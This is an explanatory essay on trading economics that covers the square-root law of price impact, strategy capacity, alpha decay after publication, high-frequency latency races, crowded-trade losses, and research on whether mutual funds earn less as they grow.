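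But random steps go down as often as up, while large purchases push prices up on average. Bouchaud and colleagues object that Bonart has explained the size of a typical price movement but not its direction. They think the argument works only if market participants can tell which anonymous trades come from the same investor. On one reading of Bonart's theory, the law should then fail for an isolated order placed long after the investor's last one. CFM's records do not seem to show this, though Bouchaud and colleagues say they need to look again.

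They suggest another argument, based on volatility. Suppose a day's trading consists of M metaorders of equal size, in random directions. Each is 1/M of the volume and moves the price by Yσ(1/M)^δ, so together they produce a variance of Y²σ² × M^(1−2δ). If large orders cause the same share of volatility however many there are, this variance can't depend on M, so δ must be ½. Why the share should stay the same is still unexplained.

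Other researchers emphasise how traders respond to a large order. Durin, Rosenbaum and Szymanski (2023), in *The two square root laws of market impact*, model a sophisticated trader who notices that the market has overreacted to a metaorder and sells into it. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) gets an average exponent of 0.539 in simulations of 2,000 stocks, and concludes that the law requires both mechanisms. In the Tokyo data, Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between δ and the distribution of order sizes, which counts against two older theories in which δ depends on that distribution.

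The cause of price impact matters most for a trader with exceptional forecasts. If impact depends only on how many shares are for sale at each price, that trader pays the same as anyone else for an order of the same size. Bonart predicts that impact is closer to proportional to order size when trades are based on strong short-term information, and cites two studies that found this.

### How much money can a forecast use?

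Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by α, before any impact of its own. Call this the trader's edge. The price follows the square-root curve while the metaorder is running, so when a quarter of the order is complete the price has already made half of its move. The average of √r as r goes from 0 to 1 is ⅔, which means that the trader pays on average two-thirds of the final impact. Leaving out the cost of selling later, the profit on an order of Q dollars is

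profit = αQ − ⅔ × Yσ√(Q/V) × Q

The cost of adding one more dollar to the order is the final impact, Yσ√(Q/V). The trader should keep buying until that equals the edge:

Yσ√(Q/V) = α, so Q = V(α / Yσ)²

The average cost is then ⅔α. Two-thirds of the edge has gone on price impact, and the trader keeps the other third:

profit = αQ / 3 = Vα³ / (3Y²σ²)

For the share in the earlier example, with V = $1 billion, σ = 2% and Y = 1, a trader who has one forecast a day with an edge of 0.1% profits most by ordering $2.5 million each time, which makes about $830 a day.

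| Edge | Best order | Share of daily volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $625,000 | 0.06% | $104 |
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | 0.25% | $833 |
| 0.2% | $10 million | 1% | $6,667 |
| 0.4% | $40 million | 4% | $53,333 |
| 0.6% | $90 million | 9% | $180,000 |

When better forecasts double a trader's edge, the profit is eight times as large, because the trader buys four times as much and keeps twice as much on each dollar.

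The factor of eight depends on Y staying the same as the trader improves. In Kyle's model, doubling the quality of the forecast only doubles the profit, because market makers know about the improvement and move prices further in response. If impact were proportional to order size and market makers did not react to the improvement, the profit would be four times as large.

The table stops at 9% of volume because the law is reliable only up to about 10%. For an edge of 2%, the formula gives an optimal purchase of an entire day's volume and a profit of $6.7 million. If the trader stopped at $100 million, a tenth of the volume, it would pay an average of 0.42% in impact and make about $1.6 million. Better forecasts still increase profit for a trader who keeps to that limit, but doubling the edge no longer multiplies profit by eight.

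The best order size and the profit also depend on Y. If Y is 0.5 instead of 1, the best order for an edge of 0.1% is $10 million and the profit is $3,300.

A trader who isn't sure about Y should err toward trading too little. An order half the best size earns 79% of the maximum profit, while one twice the best size earns 34% and one 2.25 times the best size earns nothing. Hey and colleagues find a similar imbalance in a more detailed model in which impact fades over time. In that model, traders who overestimate the cost of large orders give up some profit, but those who underestimate it, or who assume that impact fades faster than it does, can lose money even when their forecasts are right.

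CFM's *Packed in like sardines* (2019) works through an example using costs from real trading. A trader expects to make 8 cents a share on a stock with a daily volume of 15 million shares. Buying 150,000 shares should make $12,000 before costs and cost $3,900 to execute, leaving $8,100. Buying 600,000 shares raises the expected gain to $48,000 and the cost to $31,200, leaving $16,800. The trader buys four times as many shares for only about twice the profit, and by the square-root law, buying more would add almost nothing.

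### Rivals use up the same capacity

CFM cites evidence that buying a given amount moves the price just as much whether one large investor buys it or several smaller ones do. Q in the formula should therefore include the orders of every trader acting on the same forecast.

Suppose ten traders share the 0.1% edge, and each buys $2.5 million because it thinks it is alone. Together they buy $25 million and push the price up by 0.32%, more than three times the rise the forecast justified. Each pays an average of 0.21% above the starting price for an asset worth only 0.1% above it, and loses about $2,800. In the model of Landier and colleagues, traders who underestimate how many competitors are using a similar signal also do much worse.

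CFM used a database of institutional orders to estimate how a trader's own size would reduce the profit on its 8-cent trade. It estimated the largest possible gain at $5,400 on a typical day, $16,000 on a less crowded day and $640 on a more crowded one. For its own orders, CFM gives a figure of $22,000, though it was also promoting its skill in executing them.

### Selling again, and forecasts that fade

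The trader usually has to sell what it bought, and selling pushes the price down. If the impact of the purchase has faded by then, price impact costs the trader as much on the sale as it did on the purchase. The most profitable order is then a quarter as large as before, and it earns a quarter of the profit. In the example, the order falls from $2.5 million to $625,000 and the profit from $833 to $208.

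How long impact lasts therefore matters. Early studies found that about two-thirds of it remained after the order ended, but Donier and Bonart describe later work that subtracted the price changes the traders had predicted and found almost no lasting impact. Hey and colleagues estimate that impact decays quickly at first. In their model, it grows roughly with the square root of a running total of past orders, and an order's weight in that total falls to about 37% after 0.2 days. Impact therefore falls to about 62% of its peak within 0.2 days after trading stops.

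Forecasts fade as well, and a trader with a fading forecast has to hurry. In Hey and colleagues' model, the best level of impact during trading is

I = ⅔ (1 + τ/θ) α

where τ is the time in which a past order's weight falls to 37%, and θ is the time in which the forecast shrinks to 37% of its size. With τ at 0.2 days, a forecast that fades over ten days justifies an impact of 68% of the edge. One that fades over a single day justifies 80%.

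### Fast strategies and slow ones

Suppose two traders are equally good at forecasting the same share, in the sense that their forecasts have the same correlation with what happens. One predicts the next day and the other the next 25 days. Volatility grows with the square root of time, so the slower trader's edge is five times as large. After the costs of buying and selling, the square-root law gives:

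| | One-day forecasts | 25-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Edge per trade | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Best order | $625,000 | $15.6 million |
| Profit per trade | $208 | $26,000 |
| Trades per year | 250 | 10 |
| Profit per year | $52,000 | $260,000 |
| Profit per dollar of position | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The slow strategy makes five times as much money as the fast one but earns only a fifth as much on each dollar. The fast strategy also makes 25 times as many independent bets, so its results are much steadier.

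Investors who care about steady returns trade well below the order size that maximizes dollar profit. If a position's volatility grows in proportion to its size, the Sharpe ratio at that order size is a third of what it would be without price impact. An investor who will accept a fall in the Sharpe ratio of no more than 30% can trade about a fifth of the profit-maximizing size and make 43% of the maximum profit.

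Landier and Thesmar derived a formula for this trade-off when a strategy trades repeatedly. For an investor who will accept a 30% lower Sharpe ratio, the strategy's largest workable scale, or capacity, depends on its Sharpe ratio before trading costs, the strength of price impact, and how quickly the signal fades. They measure scale in dollar volatility, the typical size of the portfolio's gains and losses. Landier and colleagues applied the formula to four well-known stock strategies and found that a "quality" strategy had about ten times the capacity of the others because its signal fades so slowly. Capacity was higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s because shares had become easier to trade.

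Signals that last are cheap to trade on because the portfolio rarely changes. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025), in *Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets*, estimate that strategies based on financial ratios such as profitability cost 0.17% to 0.41% a year to trade, if traders use whichever is cheaper, the closing auction or ordinary trading. Even a fast strategy may lose little if it stays small compared with its market. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* calculates that price impact lowers the Sharpe ratio of trend followers, who make up about 1% of trading in their markets, by roughly 0.1.

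Published estimates of the same strategy's capacity in dollars can differ by a factor of more than 100. Quantpedia's *What is the Capacity of Smart Beta Strategies?* summarises a study by Ratcliffe, Miranda and Ang that puts the capacity of momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners, at $65 billion if the fund makes each round of trades in one day. For buying small companies, a much slower strategy, the study gives $5 trillion. CFM cites another study that puts momentum below $100 million and small companies at about $30 billion. Both studies give the slower strategy far more capacity, but they agree on little else. CFM notes that the lower figures come from textbook portfolios not designed for large sums.

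Both studies define capacity as the size at which trading costs cancel the expected gain. If costs follow the square-root law, dollar profit peaks at 44% of that size, or about $29 billion for the larger estimate of momentum's capacity. Ratcliffe and colleagues also find that trading over five days raises momentum's capacity to $320 billion. This result is hard to reconcile with the square-root law, in which trading more slowly does not reduce an order's impact.

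### Spreading the money over many assets

Each extra dollar in the same share earns less, so traders do better by finding more shares to trade. A trader with a separate one-day forecast for each of 400 shares like the one in the example would buy $250 million of shares a day and make about $21 million a year after trading costs. Putting all $250 million into one share would raise its price by about 1%, ten times the edge.

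A firm can also reduce its trading costs by combining signals. If one signal leads it to buy a share and another leads it to sell the same share, it can cancel the two orders and avoid the cost of both. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* shows that capacity rises as this netting reduces trading. In *What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?*, DeMiguel, Martin-Utrera and Uppal find that institutions using different signals unintentionally reduce each other's impact costs, which raises capacity by 45%.

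### When the forecast is about the whole market

A trader who buys some shares and sells others short puts little new money into the stock market as a whole. Someone betting that the entire market will rise cannot offset their purchases with short sales, so their impact may be much larger. According to Bouchaud, the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that each dollar spent on the whole stock market raises its total value by about $5, even if the buyer knows nothing. For a single company, the figure is about $1. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis. Standard models of rational investors predict a rise of about one cent.

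In a simplified version of their argument, investment funds own all the shares and must keep 80% of their assets in shares and 20% in bonds. An outsider buys $1 of shares from the funds and pays with $1 of bonds. The funds now have an extra $1 of bonds, so they need shares worth $4 more than those they held before the sale. There are no new shares to buy, so the price has to rise until the shares they still own are worth that much. Together with the outsider's $1 of shares, this makes the whole market worth $5 more.

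Many economists doubt that buying alone can move prices so far for so long. The example works because the funds keep to 80% whatever happens to the price. In standard theory, some investors would see that shares had become expensive for no good reason and sell until the price came back down. Bouchaud sides with Gabaix and Koijen, partly because trading seems to cause most market volatility, even when there is no news.

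Measurements of large orders do not settle the argument. Bouchaud calculates that buying 1% of a day's volume in a typical company initially raises its market value by about $25 for every dollar spent. For the long-run effect to be $1, only 4% of that impact has to last. Studies of orders from uninformed traders find that the impact falls close to zero, but a remainder of 4% is very hard to distinguish from zero. In Bouchaud's example, it would be 0.005% of the share price, while the price moves by about 2.5% a day. Detecting it after one day, at two standard deviations, would take about a million independent orders.

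How much a forecast of the whole market could earn depends heavily on which of these estimates is correct. In a market worth $50 trillion, spending $100 billion on shares would raise prices by 1% if Gabaix and Koijen are right, so a trader who had forecast a 1% rise could not profit by buying more. If the rational models are right, the lasting rise would be 0.002%.

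## How quickly does a trading advantage disappear?

A trader can lose an advantage in two ways, both forms of alpha decay. A forecast about one share stops being useful once the price reaches the level the trader expected. If that happens quickly, the trader has little time to invest on the forecast. A method for producing forecasts, such as buying shares that look cheap compared with their companies' profits, can work for years, but it earns less as other traders discover it, so traders who rely on such methods have to keep finding new ones.

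### How long a forecast lasts

*Alpha Decay* (Di Mascio, Lines and Naik, 2017) measured how long professional investors' forecasts stay useful. It used the daily trades and holdings of 692 portfolios that 206 companies managed between 2001 and 2013, mostly for pension funds. The data included 1.15 million orders, worth $1.8 trillion in total.

Outsiders can't see when a manager has a new idea about a company, so the researchers assumed that a manager had one when he or she traded a share after not trading it for at least 18 months. They then tracked the share's alpha, which is its return after adjusting for the market's return and for the different returns that small companies, cheap companies and recent winners tend to earn.

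The average share the managers bought earned an alpha of 0.36% in the first month after purchase. The monthly alpha then shrank, reaching zero after about a year. Cumulative alpha was 0.59% after three months and 1.29% after twelve, with about half of the twelve-month total earned by the fourth month. Prices did not fall back afterwards, as they would have if the managers' buying had pushed them up temporarily. The managers showed no such skill when selling, and the shares they sold went on to earn a slightly positive alpha.

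Managers traded on their forecasts slowly. They bought about a third of their final position in the first month, half by the end of the second and 90% by the end of the eighth. They missed part of the gain on the shares they bought late, but small purchases revealed less of what they knew. A shortage of cash does not seem to have held them back, because unexpected inflows did not lead them to buy more.

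Managers bought faster when they faced more competition. The researchers used the number of analysts who cover a share as a rough measure of how many informed rivals a manager faces. Where that number was one standard deviation higher, managers bought 16% to 25% more in the first three months, and their alpha over those months was 30% to 40% lower. After six months, the number of analysts made no difference to alpha. Alpha was higher at first when analysts disagreed more about a share, which suggests that rivals had different information. These results fit the models in which traders act quickly on information they share and more slowly on information that only one of them has.

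Managers bought more of the shares that many analysts cover. Those shares may contain fewer pricing mistakes, which would also lower alpha, but that would have given managers a reason to buy less of them.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Other advantages vanish almost at once. When the price of an S&P 500 futures contract jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related securities elsewhere are suddenly too cheap. Fast traders race to buy at the old prices, a practice called latency arbitrage, while the firms that posted the offers race to cancel them.

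Ordinary exchange data don't show these races because they omit failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed attempts. It identifies races as moments when several traders tried to trade the same share at the same price and only some succeeded.

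The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable based on the price a second later.

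Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races to trade first are worth about £60 million a year in the UK. They extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. These figures exclude futures, bonds and currencies.

Holden and Subrahmanyam's model predicts that traders who share the same information will compete away their profits. Races to trade first are still profitable because an exchange handles orders one at a time, so whoever arrives first gets the old price even if everyone knows it is wrong. A firm that won every race in every stock market would make about $5 billion a year before paying for its equipment. Deeper analysis would add little to that, since the losers also know which way the price is about to move.

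### What happens to a method after publication

Trading firms keep their methods secret, so most evidence on how methods decay comes from signals that academics have published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such signals from 80 studies. For each signal, they calculated the return from buying the top-ranked fifth of shares and selling short the bottom-ranked fifth.

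The average signal earned 0.58% a month during the period its original study covered. Returns were 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. Returns could fall like this for several reasons even if the original researchers reported their results honestly.

One is data mining. A researcher who tests enough worthless signals will find some that pass by luck, and those will earn nothing later.

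Luck can also make a signal that really works look better than it is. Suppose many signals truly earn 0.4% a month, but luck moves each one's measured return up or down with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If journals accept only signals that measure above 0.4%, the measured returns of the published signals will average 0.56%. Their later returns will average 0.4%, a fall of 29%, even though nobody searched through worthless signals or traded on the papers.

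Or competition may be responsible, because investors read the paper and buy the shares it favours.

McLean and Pontiff separated these causes using the delay between the end of the original data and publication, which averaged 56 months. Data mining and chance inflate a signal's returns only in the original data, while competition should grow mostly after publication. They therefore attributed at most 26 percentage points of the fall to data mining and chance together, and at least 32 points to traders who learned from publication. The 26 points are a maximum because some traders probably saw early drafts. This method can't separate data mining from chance, because both effects end with the original data.

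A general decline in all signals, perhaps because trading became cheaper, could have looked like an effect of publication. To account for this, the researchers compared each signal with the others in the same month, and still found a fall of 53%. They also found that after publication, trading volume rose in the shares that a signal picked, and short sellers concentrated more on the ones it ranked lowest. Signals declined less when they relied on shares that were risky to hold or expensive to trade. Competition explains these findings more easily than luck does.

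Returns in the first two years after publication were about the same as just before it, and much of the loss came in the third and fourth years. *Understanding Alpha Decay* offers one possible reason. When investors discover that a group of shares is underpriced, their buying raises the price and gives existing owners an unusually good return. A method's record can therefore look excellent just as its advantage is disappearing. For the most commonly studied signals, the paper finds a gap of about 1.4% a year between measured and true alpha.

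Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more weight on faulty research. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. The best predictor of the size of the drop was the year of publication, and the drop grew by about 5 percentage points for each later year. Researchers may have begun to mine data harder, or competitors may have begun to react faster.

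Signs of overfitting, where a researcher fits a strategy to chance patterns in the data, also helped predict the loss. Performance fell further for strategies that needed more calculation steps or whose results depended heavily on a few observations. Measures of how easily other traders could exploit a strategy added almost nothing to the prediction.

Both studies may be right. Competition could reduce the returns of most published strategies by a similar proportion, and overfitted strategies could lose even more.

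### What is left after trading costs

Published signals still seem to earn some return. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) lists three common explanations: the signals involve risks that the researchers' measure of beta misses, trading costs use up the profit, or practical obstacles stop investors from taking it.

Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, tested the cost explanation with 204 signals. They deducted half the bid-ask spread from a strategy's returns each time it traded, and let the strategies trade in ways that reduced these costs.

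| What the estimate covers | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Original study period, before costs | 0.68% |
| Original study period, after costs | 0.44% |
| After publication, after costs | 0.09% |
| After publication and since 2005, after costs | 0.04% |

Even 0.04% is too high, because it leaves out price impact and the fees for borrowing shares to sell short, which average roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a month. The strongest signals earned about 0.1% a month after Chen and Velikov adjusted for luck. Combinations of many signals earned about 0.2% a month, down from about 1.8% before 2006.

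More complicated methods may still work. Chen and Velikov cite a model that made 2.1% a month after costs between 1991 and 2014, but only if it could trade the shares of the smallest companies. Those shares trade too little for a large fund to earn close to that return on all its assets.

### Do methods last longer outside the United States?

Foreign markets offer another way to check whether a pattern is luck. One that appeared in US data by chance is unlikely to appear in German data too. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2017) tested 231 signals on data from 39 countries between 1980 and 2015. Before trading costs, with every share weighted equally, the average signal earned 0.49% a month abroad and 0.58% in the United States. In the published version, which covers 241 signals, Jacobs and Müller (2020) conclude that most reflect real pricing mistakes rather than data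 mining.

After publication, returns from trading signals fell by 60% to 65% in the United States, but none of the other 38 countries showed a reliable fall. This difference is hard to explain. From 2004 to 2015, with larger companies given more weight, the average signal earned 0.16% a month in the United States and 0.38% abroad.

Anyone can read a finance journal, so competition should have reduced returns everywhere. Jacobs and Müller think the most likely reasons for the difference are that foreign markets are harder to trade in and attract less money from quantitative funds, which choose trades with mathematical models. They still find part of the difference puzzling. Investors may not have been able to earn all of the returns abroad, since the study's figures leave out trading costs.

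Other studies suggest the signals are less robust. Falck and colleagues found that the Sharpe ratios of their strategies were about 90% lower in foreign markets than in the original US data. Much of the gap arose because foreign markets have fewer stocks, which makes it harder to spread risk. After adjusting for that, they found ratios 25% to 50% lower, similar to the fall after publication in the United States. In *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2017), Linnainmaa and Roberts found that few signals persisted outside the data in which researchers had discovered them, and they doubted that investors learn much from academic papers.

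A trader with an old method may therefore do better in a market that has attracted fewer rivals. But these markets are often smaller or more expensive to trade in, so the method may have less capacity there.

### When everyone has to sell at once

Competition lowers average returns and also leads rivals to hold the same shares, which can turn a slow decline in returns into a sudden loss. McLean and Pontiff found that after a signal was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published signals and less closely with those of signals not yet published.

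Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, $300 million in shares it has bought and $300 million in shares it has sold short, which gives it a leverage of 6. A rival with similar positions needs cash, so it sells the shares that both funds own and buys back the ones that both have sold short. If the owned shares fall by 2% and the shorted ones rise by 2%, the first fund loses $12 million. It now has $88 million of its own money supporting $600 million of positions, so its leverage has risen to 6.8. To bring it back to 6, the fund must close $72 million of positions, which pushes prices further in the same direction and hurts other funds with similar positions.

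Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, argued that this is how the "quant quake" spread. Many quantitative stock funds had unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August. Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more large portfolios had been liquidated quickly, probably because a lender had demanded more cash or a firm had decided to cut its risk. They inferred this indirectly, from a database of hedge funds and a simulated trading strategy.

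Khandani and Lo (2011) later looked at individual transactions and identified a small wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1pm. Market makers seem to have made things worse. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-making strategy and found that it lost heavily that week, although it was profitable before and after. They concluded that market makers had begun pulling out their money on 8 August, when funds most needed someone to trade with.

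The losses of summer 2025 were slower and smaller. According to a Goldman Sachs note cited in Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), quantitative funds were down 3.6% late in July, though still up 8.3% for the year. The funds lost money while trying to leave crowded trades, especially short positions in shares whose prices were rising. Short sellers who exit have to buy the shares back, which raises the price further and increases the losses of those who are still short.

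Funds recovered some of the losses in the last week of July. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that the funds Goldman tracks finished the month down about 2%. Qube Research & Technologies' main fund lost 4.5% in July but was still up more than 13% for the year. Hedge funds of all kinds gained 1.1% on average that month, according to *Hedge funds gain 1.1% in July, event-driven strategies lead* (2025), so the losses were specific to quantitative trading.

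Crowded trades hurt funds again in 2026. *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, a July Reuters report by Mackenzie and Cooper, said the average gain for the year at funds using algorithms had dropped from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8%, with many funds caught in crowded trades. Institutional Investor reported that technology-focused hedge funds entered July with unusually large holdings of popular shares, and that crowded trades fell by 10.6%.

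A fund that survives such a loss may find that its method still works. But if it has borrowed so much that it has to sell near the bottom, it will miss the recovery. So a fund that knows its positions are crowded has reason to use less leverage than its past returns suggest is safe.

### Finding new signals faster than the old ones fade

A firm can keep earning money from methods that decay if it keeps finding new ones. Suppose each year's research adds signals that earn $20 million a year, and all existing signals lose 20% of their earning power each year. Profit rises until the yearly loss equals the yearly gain:

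steady profit = yearly gain from new signals / fraction lost each year = $20 million / 0.2 = $100 million

If rivals learn to copy the signals faster and the loss rises to 40% a year, the steady profit falls to $50 million. The firm would have to double its discoveries to get back to $100 million. If it stopped doing research, after three years it would keep about half of its profit with a 20% annual loss, but only about a fifth with a 40% annual loss.

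The loss rate also determines how much a discovery is worth. A signal that starts out earning $1 million a year will earn about $5 million over its life if its earnings fall 20% a year, and $2.5 million if they fall 40%. Spending $3 million on research to find that signal would be worthwhile only at the lower loss rate.

Secrecy helps a trading advantage last longer. Falck and colleagues note that competition is much less of a concern for investors whose ideas leak out slowly than for those who use published research. A secretive firm's methods may therefore lose value more slowly than published signals do. But rivals can find the same pattern on their own, and a new signal that picks many of the same shares as an old one adds less profit because the two share the same capacity.

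AI could raise both rates, but there is little direct evidence so far that it has shortened the life of trading signals. *LLMs and the Shortening Shelf Life of Copyable Alpha*, a post on the Interactive Brokers website, describes two studies by Bowles and colleagues of signals based on company information. One found that returns were concentrated in the first month after the information came out. The other found that traders could predict the signals before then and earn an annualized 2.8% in the quarter before release. In recent data, more of the return came several quarters before release. Traders using language models to anticipate company reports could explain this shift, but so could better data and ordinary computing.

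If AI doubled one firm's discoveries and left its rivals unchanged, the firm's steady profit would double from $100 million to $200 million. Profit would take about three years to get halfway there, because the new signals build up gradually. If rivals adopted the same tools and the loss rate also doubled, the firm's profit would return to $100 million, and the firm would have to keep discovering twice as much as it originally did to hold it there.

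## Do investment funds earn less as they grow?

Price impact should lower a fund's percentage return as the fund grows, and competition should lower it further. But for decades, mutual fund managers seemed to have no skill, and so no extra return for growth to reduce. The average fund did no better than the market after fees, and funds that beat the market one year rarely kept doing so. Many economists concluded that the winners had been lucky, but *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that highly skilled managers could produce the same records.

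### Where the profit from skill goes

In Berk and Green's model, investors compete to give their money to good managers. A manager's alpha falls as the fund grows, and investors keep adding money as long as they expect to do better than in an index fund.

The invented fund from earlier has an alpha of 10% on its first dollar, and its alpha falls by one percentage point for every $1 billion it trades. Its profit peaks at $250 million a year, when it trades $5 billion at an alpha of 5%. The manager charges 1% of assets and invests any money beyond $5 billion to match the index.

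1. At $5 billion, investors earn an alpha of 5% before the fee and 4% after it, so more money arrives.
2. At $10 billion, the same $250 million is spread over twice as much money. Investors earn 2.5% before the fee and 1.5% after it, which is still better than an index fund.
3. At $25 billion, they earn 1% before the fee and nothing after it. New money stops arriving.

The manager now collects 1% of $25 billion, which is the entire $250 million. With a 2% fee, the fund would stop growing at $12.5 billion and the manager would collect the same amount. Investors gain nothing from the manager's skill because skill is scarce relative to the money available to invest.

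A manager who is twice as good on the first dollar ends up with the same percentage return:

| | First manager | Better manager |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on the first dollar | 10% | 20% |
| Money actively traded | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit per year | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Fund size with a 1% fee | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| Gross alpha on the whole fund | 1% | 1% |
| Net alpha | 0% | 0% |

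The better manager trades twice as much money at twice the alpha, so he or she makes four times the profit. But the two funds have the same returns before and after fees.

Nobody in the model knows at first how good a manager is, so investors learn from each year's returns. With the figures Berk and Green chose, a fund whose active trades return 20 percentage points more than expected in its first year grows by about 57%. If the same surprise comes in the tenth year, and investors' opinion of the manager hasn't changed before then, the fund grows by only about 31%, because investors already have nine years of evidence. Either way, the new money brings expected net alpha back to zero, so past winners aren't expected to keep outperforming, even though investors were right to put money into them.

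Berk and Green adjusted the spread of managers' skill in their model until it roughly matched how long real funds survive and how strongly money follows performance. In the adjusted model, the average manager had an alpha of 6.5% on the first dollar, and about 80% of managers could beat a 1.5% fee on at least their first dollar. These figures depend on the model being right, and Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that it mishandles what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size.

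Real investors are also slower than those in the model. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that some of the worst funds keep doing badly because their investors don't withdraw their money. But investors do seem to take size into account. Van Binsbergen, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Capital Allocation and the Market for Mutual Funds*, found that good performance attracts less new money to funds whose returns fall faster as they grow.

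### Measuring skill in dollars

If flows of investors' money even out funds' percentage returns, researchers have to measure skill in dollars. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, give the example of Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, Lynch's gross alpha was 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, it was 0.2% a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His value added, which is gross alpha multiplied by assets, rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

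Berk and van Binsbergen estimated value added for 5,974 actively managed US share funds between 1977 and 2011. They compared each fund with the mix of Vanguard index funds then available to investors that tracked it most closely. The average fund added $270,000 a month, or $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars. That average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer. Weighting every fund equally lowers it to $140,000 a month, because less skilled managers go out of business sooner.

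Value added varied widely among funds. The median fund lost $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds had a positive value added. A fund at the 90th percentile added $750,000 a month, and one at the 99th added $7.82 million, or about $94 million a year. Mutual funds as a group added value because the better managers ran most of the money. Only about half of the average fund's value added came from choosing shares and timing the market. The other half came from providing a ready-made diversified portfolio, for which an investor would otherwise have paid Vanguard.

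Luck could produce a spread like this, but lucky funds should not stay ahead. Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by their records and followed them for the next three to ten years. The funds in the top tenth each added around $2 million a month, more than any other group over every period. A fund's current fee income predicted its later value added even better than its past value added did, which suggests that investors can recognise skill. Investors gained little from it, as in Berk and Green's model, since the average net alpha was close to zero.

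These estimates leave out the money that many managers run in the same strategy for pension funds and other institutions, in separate accounts. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Remeasuring Scale in Active Management*, matched US share funds with institutional accounts whose returns were almost identical. By 2023 these accounts held $3.37 trillion, about two-thirds as much as all the actively managed US share funds in the study. Including them raised the average value added from $0.58 million a quarter to $1.75 million. In an earlier version of the paper, the lower figure was not reliably different from zero, so the evidence of skill in their data depends on including these accounts.

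### Does size itself lower returns?

Berk and Green assume that a fund's returns fall as it grows. This is difficult to test because better managers attract more money, so comparing large funds with small ones can hide how much size lowers returns.

Comparing each fund with itself at different sizes avoids that problem but creates another. When an unskilled fund beats the market by luck, it ends the year larger, because its shares have risen and new investors have joined. The luck doesn't last, so the fund earns less when large than it did when small. An unlucky fund shrinks, and its returns then improve. In both cases size appears to hurt returns even if it has no effect.

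Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, avoided both problems. They compared each fund with itself, but judged whether it had become large using only its earlier sizes, which later luck cannot affect. In simulations where size had no effect, the two older methods wrongly detected one at least 98% of the time. The new method did so 6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance in such a test. But it is also much less sensitive, and detected the effect only about a fifth of the time when each extra $100 million lowered simulated returns by 0.3 percentage points a month.

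They then applied the method to US share funds from 1993 to 2011. Each extra $100 million lowered a fund's return by an estimated 0.025 percentage points a year, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The size of the whole industry had a clearer effect. When the share of the US stock market owned by active mutual funds rose by one percentage point, a typical fund's return fell by almost 0.4 percentage points a year. Including data back to 1979 halves this estimate. The effect was stronger for funds that traded often or held small companies, and controlling for a steady trend over time did not eliminate it.

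Growing competition could explain why better managers have not produced better returns. Pástor and colleagues estimate that the average fund's skill rose from 0.24% a month in 1979 to 0.42% in 2011, mainly because new funds were better than old ones. Over the same period, the funds' share of the market grew from 2.4% to 16.8%, and their average performance did not improve. The measure of skill adds back the returns that funds are estimated to lose to competition, so the estimated rise in skill depends on that loss being real.

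Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2021), in *Scale and Performance in Active Management are Not Negatively Related*, doubt that funds earn less as the industry grows. They attributed this effect to 168 of 332,516 monthly observations, which they considered errors, and found no effect after 2001. Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues (2021), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*, replied that half of the 168 came from the Growth Fund of America, the largest active US fund, which belonged in the data. They cleaned the data again, removing 3% of the observations, and got nearly the same result. The effect remained even when they dropped the quarter of observations with the most extreme returns, which is strong evidence against the claim that a few errors had created it.

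The effect of a fund's own size is less certain. The same reply confirmed a 2018 study by Min Zhu, which used a more sensitive version of the new method and found that a fund's own growth lowers its returns. But in a natural experiment, Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared funds with nearly identical past returns, some of which had received a higher Morningstar rating and therefore attracted much more money. Those funds did not do noticeably worse afterwards. But if an extra $100 million lowers a fund's returns by only 0.025 percentage points a year, ordinary swings in returns could easily hide the effect.

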